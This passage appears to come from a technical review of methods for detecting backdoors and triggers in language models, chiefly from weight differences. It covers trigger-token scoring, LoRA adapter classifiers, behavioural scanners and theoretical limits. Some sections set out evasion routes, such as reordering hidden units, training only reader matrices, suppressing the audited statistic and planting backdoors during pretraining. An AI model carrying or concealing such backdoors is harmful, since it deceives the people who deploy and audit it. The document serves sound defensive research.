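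Khilar searches the readers without running the suspect. Each token's vector comes from the base model, which the auditor trusts. For token k and a given layer, x(k) is the normalised vector that reaches the reader matrices when k follows a neutral opening such as "In the year", averaged over five openings. Computing these vectors for about 50,000 tokens takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse them for every suspect with the same base.

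The raw score asks how strongly the weight difference acts on a token:

σ(k) = average over matrices of |ΔW · x(k)|

Khilar computes this separately for the attention readers and the MLP readers of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten scores per token. Here ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model, not minus those of the base model itself.

This score is nearly useless on its own. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's. Fine-tuning tends to amplify directions already prominent in the base model, and tokens that lie along them score highly whatever the training data was about.

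The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. The auditor takes at least five clean fine-tunes, computes σ for every pair of them (five models make ten pairs), and records each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

with a lower limit on s(k), so that a token whose score barely varies among the clean models does not get an enormous z. In one comparison, the standardised score found the trigger in three models out of three and the raw score in none.

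One model agrees with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", which its tokeniser splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "therefore" has a raw score of 40 in this model, against a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 2 among the clean pairs, while "ledger" has a raw score of 12, against a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Therefore" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score, z, is 1, while that of "ledger" is 14. The method takes each token's highest z over the ten scores, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. In the real experiment it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

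The auditor then has to find the rest of the phrase. Khilar expects that testing obvious completions would confirm the backdoor in minutes, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The word "ledger" may not trigger the backdoor by itself, because the training data also contained decoys, such as "Basalt ledger:", with honest answers. Trying every pair of tokens in front of "ledger:" would take 2.4 billion prompts. At a million prompts per second, that is about 40 minutes, compared with 185,000 years for all four-token phrases. Trying only the words in a 50,000-word dictionary would be faster still.

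### Fourteen backdoors out of fourteen

The method identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in its main result, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar excludes because they had learned the underlying task poorly. Khilar settled the procedure in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases, which makes the perfect score more credible, but chose the layers using experiments that included some of the phrases in the GPT-2 tests.

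The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each used in several training runs. Even if the models were 14 independent trials, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 19%.

The decoys address part of the problem that the control models exposed. They appeared in training as often as the trigger and shared words with it, yet the method returned a token from the trigger each time. In an early test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models but 107th in an honestly trained twin. This separates backdoored from honest models better than the reader search of Petrowitsch and colleagues did, but the result comes from one design, and the two studies differ in almost everything else.

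These results come from a single-author preprint about a synthetic task. The models answered 171 questions about capital cities, in several phrasings, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Every backdoor had the same payload. The embeddings, the initial vectors for each token, stayed fixed during training, and the models in the main tests had at most about half a billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar did not compute the standardised score. Attackers who know the statistic can also defeat it (see the next section).

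### A trace that does not run the backdoor

Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate stayed at 0.97. The backdoor therefore does not need these weights to respond to the trigger, even though they reveal it. They contain a correlate of the trigger that training left behind.

Further tests suggest that the backdoor mechanism is spread over several early layers, with a good deal of redundancy. Resetting any four consecutive layers did not disable the backdoor. Disabling it required resetting the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. An attempt to hide the backdoor in a Qwen model removed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A positive result can therefore come from a model whose backdoor no longer works, which is another reason to test each candidate.

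Finding a correlate of the trigger can be enough to stop an attack. In 17 earlier models, Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token, and the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14. A further epoch of clean fine-tuning hardly helped, leaving the rate at 0.99. The edit may work where a reset fails because the base model's weights also process "ledger" as a word and pass it on to later layers. Deleting the token from the prompt takes one line of code and worked about as well as the edit in a comparison on six models, where the average success rates were 0.05 with deletion and 0.10 with the edit.

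### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned adapters

A hub screening thousands of uploads might only need to know which ones to remove. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) trained classifiers to sort LoRA adapters, the small files that hold the matrices B and A, into clean and poisoned.

Their classifier looks at one layer. It computes ΔW for the four attention matrices and describes each with five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the matrix, the share of the largest singular value in the total, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The share and the entropy measure how concentrated the change is:

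E = σ₁ / Σᵢσᵢ, and H = −Σᵢ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ

In an update with singular values 8, 1 and 1, the largest value's share of the total is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. With values 4, 3 and 3, the total is the same, but the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. If a backdoor adds one strong direction, it should raise the share and lower the entropy. Logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

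The researchers fitted the classifier and chose its threshold using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In every family, the classifier then correctly labeled all 50 new clean and all 50 new poisoned adapters. Only 1 to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training data was poisoned.

But the test adapters closely resembled the training ones and used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The result therefore shows that a classifier can recognise new examples of a backdoor it has already seen, but not whether it would recognise a different trigger. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because zero errors among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters.

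The signs of poisoning also differed between model families. The most informative measurement was the share of the largest singular value in Qwen, the kurtosis in Llama and the entropy in Gemma. For some measurements, a high value indicated poisoning in one model and a low value indicated it in another. So an auditor who moves to a new family has to train a new set of clean and poisoned adapters.

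The study also found that the payload was harder to decode when poisoned examples were rarer. The researchers decoded the strongest output direction in Llama and looked for a word from the payload, "HACK" or a variant, in the top 20, scoring its absence as 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, where the word was almost always missing from the top 20. The backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded successfully made up a far larger share of the training data.

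### What happens on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides the most quoted evidence that weight classifiers fail at scale. Its adapters turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", written like a citation of an internet standard, makes the filter label any prompt as benign. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 25 poisoned examples were enough for a 100% attack success rate, with clean accuracy at about 95%.

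The weight detector computes a single number from the weights. It measures the size of the update to each matrix, corrects for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation over all matrices. Poisoning enlarges the updates in the MLPs more than elsewhere, so the sizes become more uneven. On 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). On adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.65, and no similar measurement exceeded 0.70. The random seed of a training run affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

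The drop is informative, but the figure of 0.65 is imprecise. The larger model's test set had 19 poisoned adapters and only four clean ones, and a standard approximation puts the error of an AUROC from so few adapters at about ±0.14. The poisoning was also lighter, since 12 of the 19 had learned from ten poisoned examples or fewer, whereas the main series for the smaller model used 15 to 24. This difference is partly a consequence of scale, because five examples gave the larger model an attack success rate of 58% and had no effect on the smaller one. If large models need fewer poisoned examples, their weights may well show less trace of the poisoning. Comparing the two models with equal numbers of poisoned examples would show whether size itself also matters.

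IARPA's TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion from several years of competitive tests. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, but that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", where the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. They are pessimistic about both methods for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

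The programme also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learned from its data without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An input that exploits such a shortcut works much like a trigger, so a search that finds one reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

### Matching models in place of matching data

Unlike a probe on activations, a weight classifier needs no examples of triggered inputs. It does need examples of poisoned models, and these have to resemble the suspect model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. The table lists results from cases where they did not.

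| Detector | Difference from the models it was set up on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of update sizes (Lelle) | 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 |
| Same | Llama 3.2 1B instead of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.56 |
| Same | LoRA rank 8 instead of 16 | The old threshold caught no poisoned adapters |
| Same | LoRA rank 32 instead of 16 | The old threshold flagged every clean adapter |
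| Highest standardised token score (Khilar) | A different learning rate | Flagged two of six clean models |

Some of these mismatches are easy to repair. An adapter's rank is in its configuration file, so the auditor can set a threshold for each rank. Khilar removed the false alarms by rescaling all updates to a typical size before comparing them. For Llama, Lelle found other measurements that again gave an AUROC of 1.00, but on only six adapters. If three were clean and three poisoned, a measurement unrelated to poisoning would rank every poisoned adapter above every clean one 1 time in 20 by chance, and trying several measurements makes such a result more likely.

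The backdoor itself is harder to match, because whoever poisons the reference models can only use triggers and payloads they have thought of. Khilar's method avoids this problem by using only clean reference models. The auditor then needs to know what ordinary fine-tuning of this base model looks like, which is much easier to learn than what an unknown attacker's backdoor looks like.

### Scanners that run the suspect

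Lelle also built a detector that does not use the weights. It adds prefixes to malicious prompts and checks whether the filter starts to classify them as benign. It uses one statistic to detect when a few prefixes stand out and another to detect when many prefixes work. A threshold chosen on the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked on the larger one without adjustment. Behaviour transfers better than weight statistics here because attack success rates are comparable across models, while the normal size of an update varies between them.

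This detector depends on the prefixes instead. Its AUROC was 1.00 when the set of prefixes contained something close to the trigger and about 0.92 when it did not. In the latter case, the detector caught 83 to 87% of poisoned adapters without false alarms. It is hard to predict which prefixes will count as close. The Qwen filter, trained with a single RFC citation as its trigger, let through 96% of malicious prompts with any RFC reference in front, but only 17% of those with citations of other standards in the same form. A Llama filter trained on the same trigger responded to almost any prefix that began with "per". When the trigger was a sentence about an administrator's override, no other category of prefix set off the backdoor, and the statistic for standout prefixes failed entirely.

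*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that generates its own candidate triggers. According to Khilar, it samples from the suspect model under 510 different decoding settings and looks for text that receives an unusual share of the model's attention, as triggers do. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents (88%) with no false positives. In an earlier public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models, roughly as many as guessing with random sentences.

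The scanner's 36 out of 41 and the weight-based approach's 14 out of 14 do not show which is better, because Khilar did not run a scanner on the same models. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried one step of Microsoft's method, getting the model to leak training text. They sampled 2,000 continuations from each suspect model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's continuations. The trigger's best rank was 2,950th, and for three models it was below 71,000th out of 72,558. This suggests that a model can have a working backdoor without readily outputting the trigger, but it does not measure the full scanner's detection rate, because the full scanner samples far more widely and then filters what it finds.

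Khilar avoids such scanners mainly because they execute an untrusted model. This objection is weaker for a language model that only produces text on an isolated machine than for an agent with access to other systems. An auditor who has recovered "ledger" from the weights still has to run the suspect model to find out whether the word is part of a trigger. Reading the weights first can reduce the number of prompts needed. The behavioural sweep needs more than 200,000 prompts to try every token three times, while testing the readers' ten best candidates on 100 prompts each takes 1,000.

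## What a weight difference cannot show

Reading the weights before running a model narrows the search only if the backdoor appears in the weight difference. For that to happen, the auditor must compare the matrices that fine-tuning changed, and both checkpoints must store their hidden units in the same order. The backdoor must also stand out from everything else the model learned, and the base model must not already contain it. WeightWatch's monitor also depends on the traffic used to set its normal ranges.

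### Triggers in ordinary traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan use ordinary conversations for both the monitor and the audit. The audit can find a trigger only if at least one of the conversations contains it, but the monitor works best if none does.

Suppose that a share f of conversations contain the trigger, independently of each other. The chance that none of n conversations contains it is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn). With the 45,000 conversations that set the ranges in the backdoor tests, this gives:

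| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that calibration is free of it | Chance that an audit could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 45,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 96% | 4% |

The LoRA model that reacts to either "2024" or "OpenAI" on its own belongs in the top row, and a secret word such as BadMagic belongs below the bottom row. The audit works better with more conversations, but the monitor works worse.

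The last column is a best case, because the conversation must also activate the backdoor and somebody must recognise it. In the audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan also cut off every conversation after 1,500 characters, which excluded any trigger that appeared later in a conversation.

An operator could use the audit to protect the monitor. Any conversation that stretches a range too far is the most extreme one for that direction. With 1,160 directions, two ends to each range, and separate ranges for user and assistant, the operator would have at most 4,640 such conversations to read before switching the monitor on. Removing a suspicious conversation and recalibrating would correct the range. This should work if the trigger appears in only one or two conversations, but if it appears in hundreds, the next most extreme of them would still stretch the range.

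### Changes in matrices that nobody compared

WeightWatch and the decoding method of Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract only the writer matrices. If fine-tuning doesn't change those matrices, ΔW is zero and these methods have no difference to analyze. A backdoor can still work, because changing a writer's input also changes its output. For example, the base model already has hidden units that help it write about whales, so fine-tuning only has to change a reader matrix so that it activates those units when the trigger appears.

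Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this by training only the readers on the data for the whale backdoor with the code string. In a second model, they kept the original backdoor but reordered and rescaled the hidden units, which the next subsection explains. Both models mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of ordinary ones. The table gives the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 tokens.

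| Method | Original backdoor | Only readers trained | Hidden units reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 3,007 | 2,032 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 2,327 | 432 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 261 | 101 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 4 | 131 |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of 261 can't be a faint detection, because the writers were identical to the base model's. Their difference was therefore zero, and its singular vectors were arbitrary. A random ordering of the tokens would put one of the five whale words that high only about 2% of the time, so the J++-lens probably favours some common words whatever direction it decodes. An auditor should treat ranks in the hundreds as noise.

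ADL did better on this model than on the original, but Petrowitsch and colleagues trained this one with LoRA and the original with full fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training only the readers leaves a stronger trace on ordinary text.

The obvious remedy is to compare the readers as well. The search for triggers uses their right singular vectors, since the left ones correspond to hidden units rather than the residual stream and can't be decoded into words. On the original whale backdoor, this search returned "whale", "dolphin" and "orca". It might also expose the reader-only version, but Petrowitsch and colleagues report no result for that version.

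Another option is to compare products of matrices. In an attention head, the value matrix reads from the residual stream and the output matrix writes back to it, with only a weighted average over positions between them. Their product maps the residual stream to itself and changes if either matrix does. In the MLP, a non-linear function separates the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, so no single product describes the whole layer. Khilar tried a related comparison with the query and key matrices, which determine how much weight each position gets. It did not work, but Khilar later found a bug in the code and now considers the idea untested.

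Writer and reader differences don't cover the embedding table, and checking that table separately doesn't always reveal the trigger. The winners of the 2024 backdoor-finding competition ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings. When Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated this on their fully fine-tuned models, the highest-ranked trigger token placed between 40th and 8,106th. The method gives no ranking for their LoRA model, because LoRA left the embeddings unchanged. By contrast, Khilar cites an attack called TrojFM that changes only the embeddings of the trigger's own tokens and succeeds 94 to 98% of the time. Every writer and reader difference in such a model is zero, but comparing the embedding tables would show which few rows had changed.

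Inspecting everything has a drawback, as Khilar's search for triggers shows. The search normally reads layers 0 to 8, and it still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when fine-tuning had left layers 0 to 5 unchanged. When layers 0 to 12 were unchanged, it read the earliest changed layers and found the trigger in 4 of 8 models. Reading every second layer from 14 to 20 instead lowered this to 2 of 8.

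The search keeps each token's highest score from any layer, and some layers produce high scores even for clean models. The highest clean score ranged from 0.9 at one place in the network to 14.7 at another. If the trigger scores 5 in a quiet layer, an irrelevant token that scores 12 in a noisy one will rank above it. Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest clean score at the same place, but this reduced the success rate on ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The layers that change most in fine-tuning tend to have both the most noise and the strongest trace of the trigger, so the division shrank both.

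### The same function in a different order

The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. If a layer has two units with activations m₁ and m₂, and its writer matrix has columns w₁ and w₂, the layer adds m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ to the residual stream. Swapping the two units everywhere gives m₂w₂ + m₁w₁, which is the same vector, so the model behaves identically. But subtracting the old writer matrix from the new one gives the columns w₂ − w₁ and w₁ − w₂. The top left singular vector of this difference points along w₂ − w₁, even without any fine-tuning.

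The same happens with thousands of units. Let P be the matrix that reorders them, and let D = W_post·P − W_base be the difference an auditor would compute. The left singular vectors of D are the eigenvectors of

DDᵀ = W_post·W_postᵀ + W_base·W_baseᵀ − W_post·P·W_baseᵀ − W_base·Pᵀ·W_postᵀ

The last two terms multiply columns that belong to different units, and if those columns are unrelated, the products largely cancel. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the remaining terms add up to roughly 2W_base·W_baseᵀ. The auditor would therefore get the directions in which the base model's layer already wrote most strongly, and decoding them would reveal little about the fine-tuning.

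In the table above, reordering and rescaling the units moved the best whale word from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens. ADL and Diff Mining necessarily gave the same ranks as for the original backdoor, because the two models produce the same residual stream and outputs on every prompt.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit and reply that an auditor could notice the reordering from the size of the weight difference. The approximation for DDᵀ supports them, since it implies that D is about √2, or 1.4, times as large as the base matrix. In Khilar's small models, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the inspected weights by 0.06 to 0.11% of their size. A reordered model's difference would therefore be more than a thousand times larger than the difference from those clean fine-tunes. Longer fine-tuning changes the weights more, but it is hard to imagine a legitimate update larger than the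 matrix it started from.

If the weight difference has an abnormal size, the auditor can conclude that the two checkpoints don't line up, but not that one of them has a backdoor or what topic the backdoor concerns. The auditor could try to restore the original order by matching each column to its closest counterpart. If fine-tuning changes a column by 0.1%, the cosine similarity between its old and new versions is above 0.999999, whereas two unrelated columns with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Matching should therefore undo a simple reordering or rescaling, after which the subtraction would work again. This still needs testing, and column matching would not undo some other changes to the weights that preserve the network's function.

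### A small backdoor in a large fine-tune

Backdoors were a large part of what each model learned in the published tests. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training rows for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's examples and in half of those that Zhong and Raghunathan used for full fine-tuning. Someone who slips a few backdoor examples into a large legitimate dataset would leave a much weaker trace in the weights.

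For example, suppose a method keeps the top 20 directions of each matrix, and legitimate training produces singular values of 10 × 0.9ⁱ, starting from i = 0 (10, 9, 8.1 and so on). The backdoor adds one direction at right angles to all the others. If its singular value is 3, it ranks 13th and the method keeps it, but if its singular value is 1, it ranks 23rd and the method discards it. To be kept, it must exceed the twentieth legitimate value, 10 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.35.

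If a backdoor's strength were proportional to its share of the data, a backdoor with strength 3 at a 20% share would fall below the cut-off when its share dropped to about 9%. At 1%, it would have a strength of 0.15 and rank 41st. The real decline is probably slower, because the gradient on triggered examples stays large until the model has learned the backdoor. The model can therefore learn more from each triggered example, which partly makes up for their rarity.

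A backdoor with a low rank, such as 23rd, could still work perfectly well. A direction adds σ(v·m) to the residual stream, where σ is its strength and v·m is the match, so a direction with strength 1 and a match of 6 adds as much as one with strength 3 and a match of 2.

A backdoor can be missed even if its singular value is large enough to be kept. If the backdoor and a legitimate change have the same singular value, the SVD can return any two perpendicular blends of their directions. Both blends might lie halfway between the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Ordinary prompts that use the legitimate change would then widen the normal ranges for both blends, making the trigger harder to detect.

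Keeping 40 directions per matrix instead of 20 would include the backdoor that ranked 23rd. It would also double the bound on the false-alarm rate, from about 5.2% to 10.3% with 45,000 calibration inputs, unless the operator also doubled the calibration data.

The evidence on how much dilution matters is mixed. The monitor's results on the RLHF-poisoned models are encouraging because Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the weights of the base Llama 2 7B model, not its chat version, so the weight differences included all the changes from chat fine-tuning as well as the poisoning. But the results do not show how small the poisoned share could have been before the monitor missed it.

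Evidence on decoding is less encouraging. In the earlier tests on poisoned LoRA adapters, the payload word almost always dropped out of the top 20 when the poisoned share fell to 1%. Khilar also cites Huster and colleagues' observation that spare capacity in a model may hide poisoning from weight analysis. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below 20%.

### No clean base model

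Some developers release a chat model without the checkpoint it came from. To test the monitor in that case, Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights of the five RLHF-poisoned models. They also trimmed the most extreme 0.01% of calibration values at each end to give the approach a better chance.

| Model | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms, held-out chats |
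|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| trojan3 | 41.2% | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| trojan4 | 6.4% | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

With subtraction, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model and less than 1% of ordinary chats. Without subtraction, it flagged a smaller share of triggered prompts than of ordinary chats in trojan1 and trojan4.

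Even the two perfect scores are hard to interpret. All the triggered prompts were harmful requests, and the results don't include the same requests without the trigger. At a threshold this loose, the monitor may have flagged the harmful content rather than the trigger, as the activation-difference detector did on several of these models.

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the failures come mainly from noise left over from the model's random starting weights. This is plausible given the relative sizes of W_base and ΔW, which add up to the fine-tuned matrix. If ΔW is a thousandth of the size of W_base, the fine-tuned matrix's 20 strongest directions mostly describe what the layer did before fine-tuning. An auditor would get roughly the same directions from a reordered model.

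A backdoor planted in pretraining creates a harder problem, because the auditor has a base model but it is not clean. Write the base model's weights as W₀ + B, where B is the part that carries the backdoor, and let F be the change from fine-tuning. The subtraction gives

(W₀ + B + F) − (W₀ + B) = F

The backdoor cancels exactly, however strong it is. Gaperon's developers planted its language-switching triggers in this way.

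This may not take much poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly depended on model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. A developer therefore can't assume that a huge training set will make a small number of poisoned documents harmless.

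An auditor with a checkpoint from early in pretraining could subtract that instead. If the model saw the poisoned documents later, the difference would contain B, but also nearly everything else the model learned, so B would be far more diluted than in any of the tests. Methods that examine a single model, such as Microsoft's scanner, avoid this problem because they don't need a clean base.

### Backdoors that no auditor could find

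An attacker who knows which statistic an auditor computes can train a model to suppress it, and Khilar found that this does not necessarily weaken the backdoor. The auditor can then switch to another statistic. Theorists have studied whether one side must eventually win.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known negative answer. It defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. As Khilar summarises, the paper proves that such backdoors exist for certain two-layer networks with random features, even if the auditor can read all the weights. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, much as the security of encryption does. One is sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint direction with few non-zero entries in random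 data. In that construction, the backdoor is such a direction among weights that otherwise look random, so the auditor would have to solve the hard problem to find it.

Khilar also cites two extensions from 2026. Choudhary and colleagues obtained similar results for pretrained image models. For a class of deep networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa constructed backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect. These results also limit attempts to recover triggers, because an auditor who recovered a trigger could detect the backdoor by testing it.

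In all of these constructions, the attacker builds the weights directly rather than relying on training with bad examples. None of them involves a language model that the auditor can compare with its own trusted base.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a question closer to the one WeightWatch's monitor tries to answer. An attacker replaces a function with one that gives a different answer on a trigger input and agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives the replacement and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker may choose any replacement from a known class F, but the attacker's strategy has to work for a trigger drawn at random from the normal inputs.

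According to Khilar's summary, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the two functions may differ, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class F is, as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label with every possible combination of yes and no.

The formula implies that a rarer change is easier to detect. If a defender runs the altered function on fewer than about 1/ε random inputs, probably none will show the changed behaviour. The defender can then learn a new copy of the function from these outputs. If the copy and the altered function disagree on the suspicious input, that input is probably the trigger. A smaller ε allows more examples, which make the copy more accurate. If the constant in the formula is 1, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 gives the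 defender 99% confidence when ε is one in 100,000, but no better than chance when ε is one in 1,000.

This strategy is impractical for a language model because learning a fresh copy means training another language model. The VC dimension of a neural network also grows at least roughly with its number of weights, so for a model with seven billion parameters, ε would have to be well below one in seven billion. Christiano and colleagues also show, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defender can succeed against every function that a program of moderate size can compute. But they found that inspection works better than relearning for decision trees, where a defender can recognise the trigger from the tree's structure without running the tree on any further inputs.

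*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) presents an argument for optimism, which Khilar credits to Kaneko. It considers an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. The verifier is the rule that decides whether an input counts as triggered. For BadMagic, the verifier checks for a single word, which a defender could block. A more complex verifier could accept unlimited triggers, so the attacker would always have a new one when the defender blocked the previous one.

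The model has to learn the verifier from the labels of the poisoned examples, so successful poisoning shows that an efficient algorithm can learn the verifier from examples. A defender can then reconstruct it with no more samples than the attacker used. Poisoning cannot install a verifier that is not learnable. For example, a rule such as "the prompt contains a valid digital signature" would be ideal for an attacker, since nobody without the secret key could produce a trigger, but a model could not learn to check signatures from labelled examples.

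A secret key doesn't help such an attacker. If the key has to be in the prompt, a defender with full access to the model can observe it there. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the defender could learn it from the same kind of data.

This concerns what is possible in principle and gives little practical help to an auditor without matching data. The paper defines learning in the PAC (probably approximately correct) sense, which measures error on a particular distribution of inputs. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains BadMagic, the rule "there is never a trigger" is right 99.9999% of the time on ordinary traffic. An auditor who learned only from that traffic could approximate the verifier very well and still know nothing about the backdoor.

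The positive and negative results do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the attacker:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The weights themselves | No efficient auditor can detect the backdoor in certain small networks |
| Christiano and colleagues | The altered function, but not the randomly drawn trigger | Detection depends on how flexible the class of functions is and how rare the change is |
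| *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* | Only the poisoned training examples | A defender can in principle reconstruct any trigger rule that the attacker can install |

The right assumption depends on where the model came from. A company that fine-tunes its own model on purchased data faces an attacker who controls only examples, so the optimistic result applies. Someone who downloads a finished model from a hub cannot rely on that result, because the uploader may have edited the weights after training. For example, the uploader could reorder the hidden units, which no set of poisoned examples would do. The optimistic result does apply to the 250 poisoned documents, because whoever wrote them did not edit the weights directly. In principle a defender could reconstruct their trigger, but not by subtracting the weights of a base model that had already learned it.
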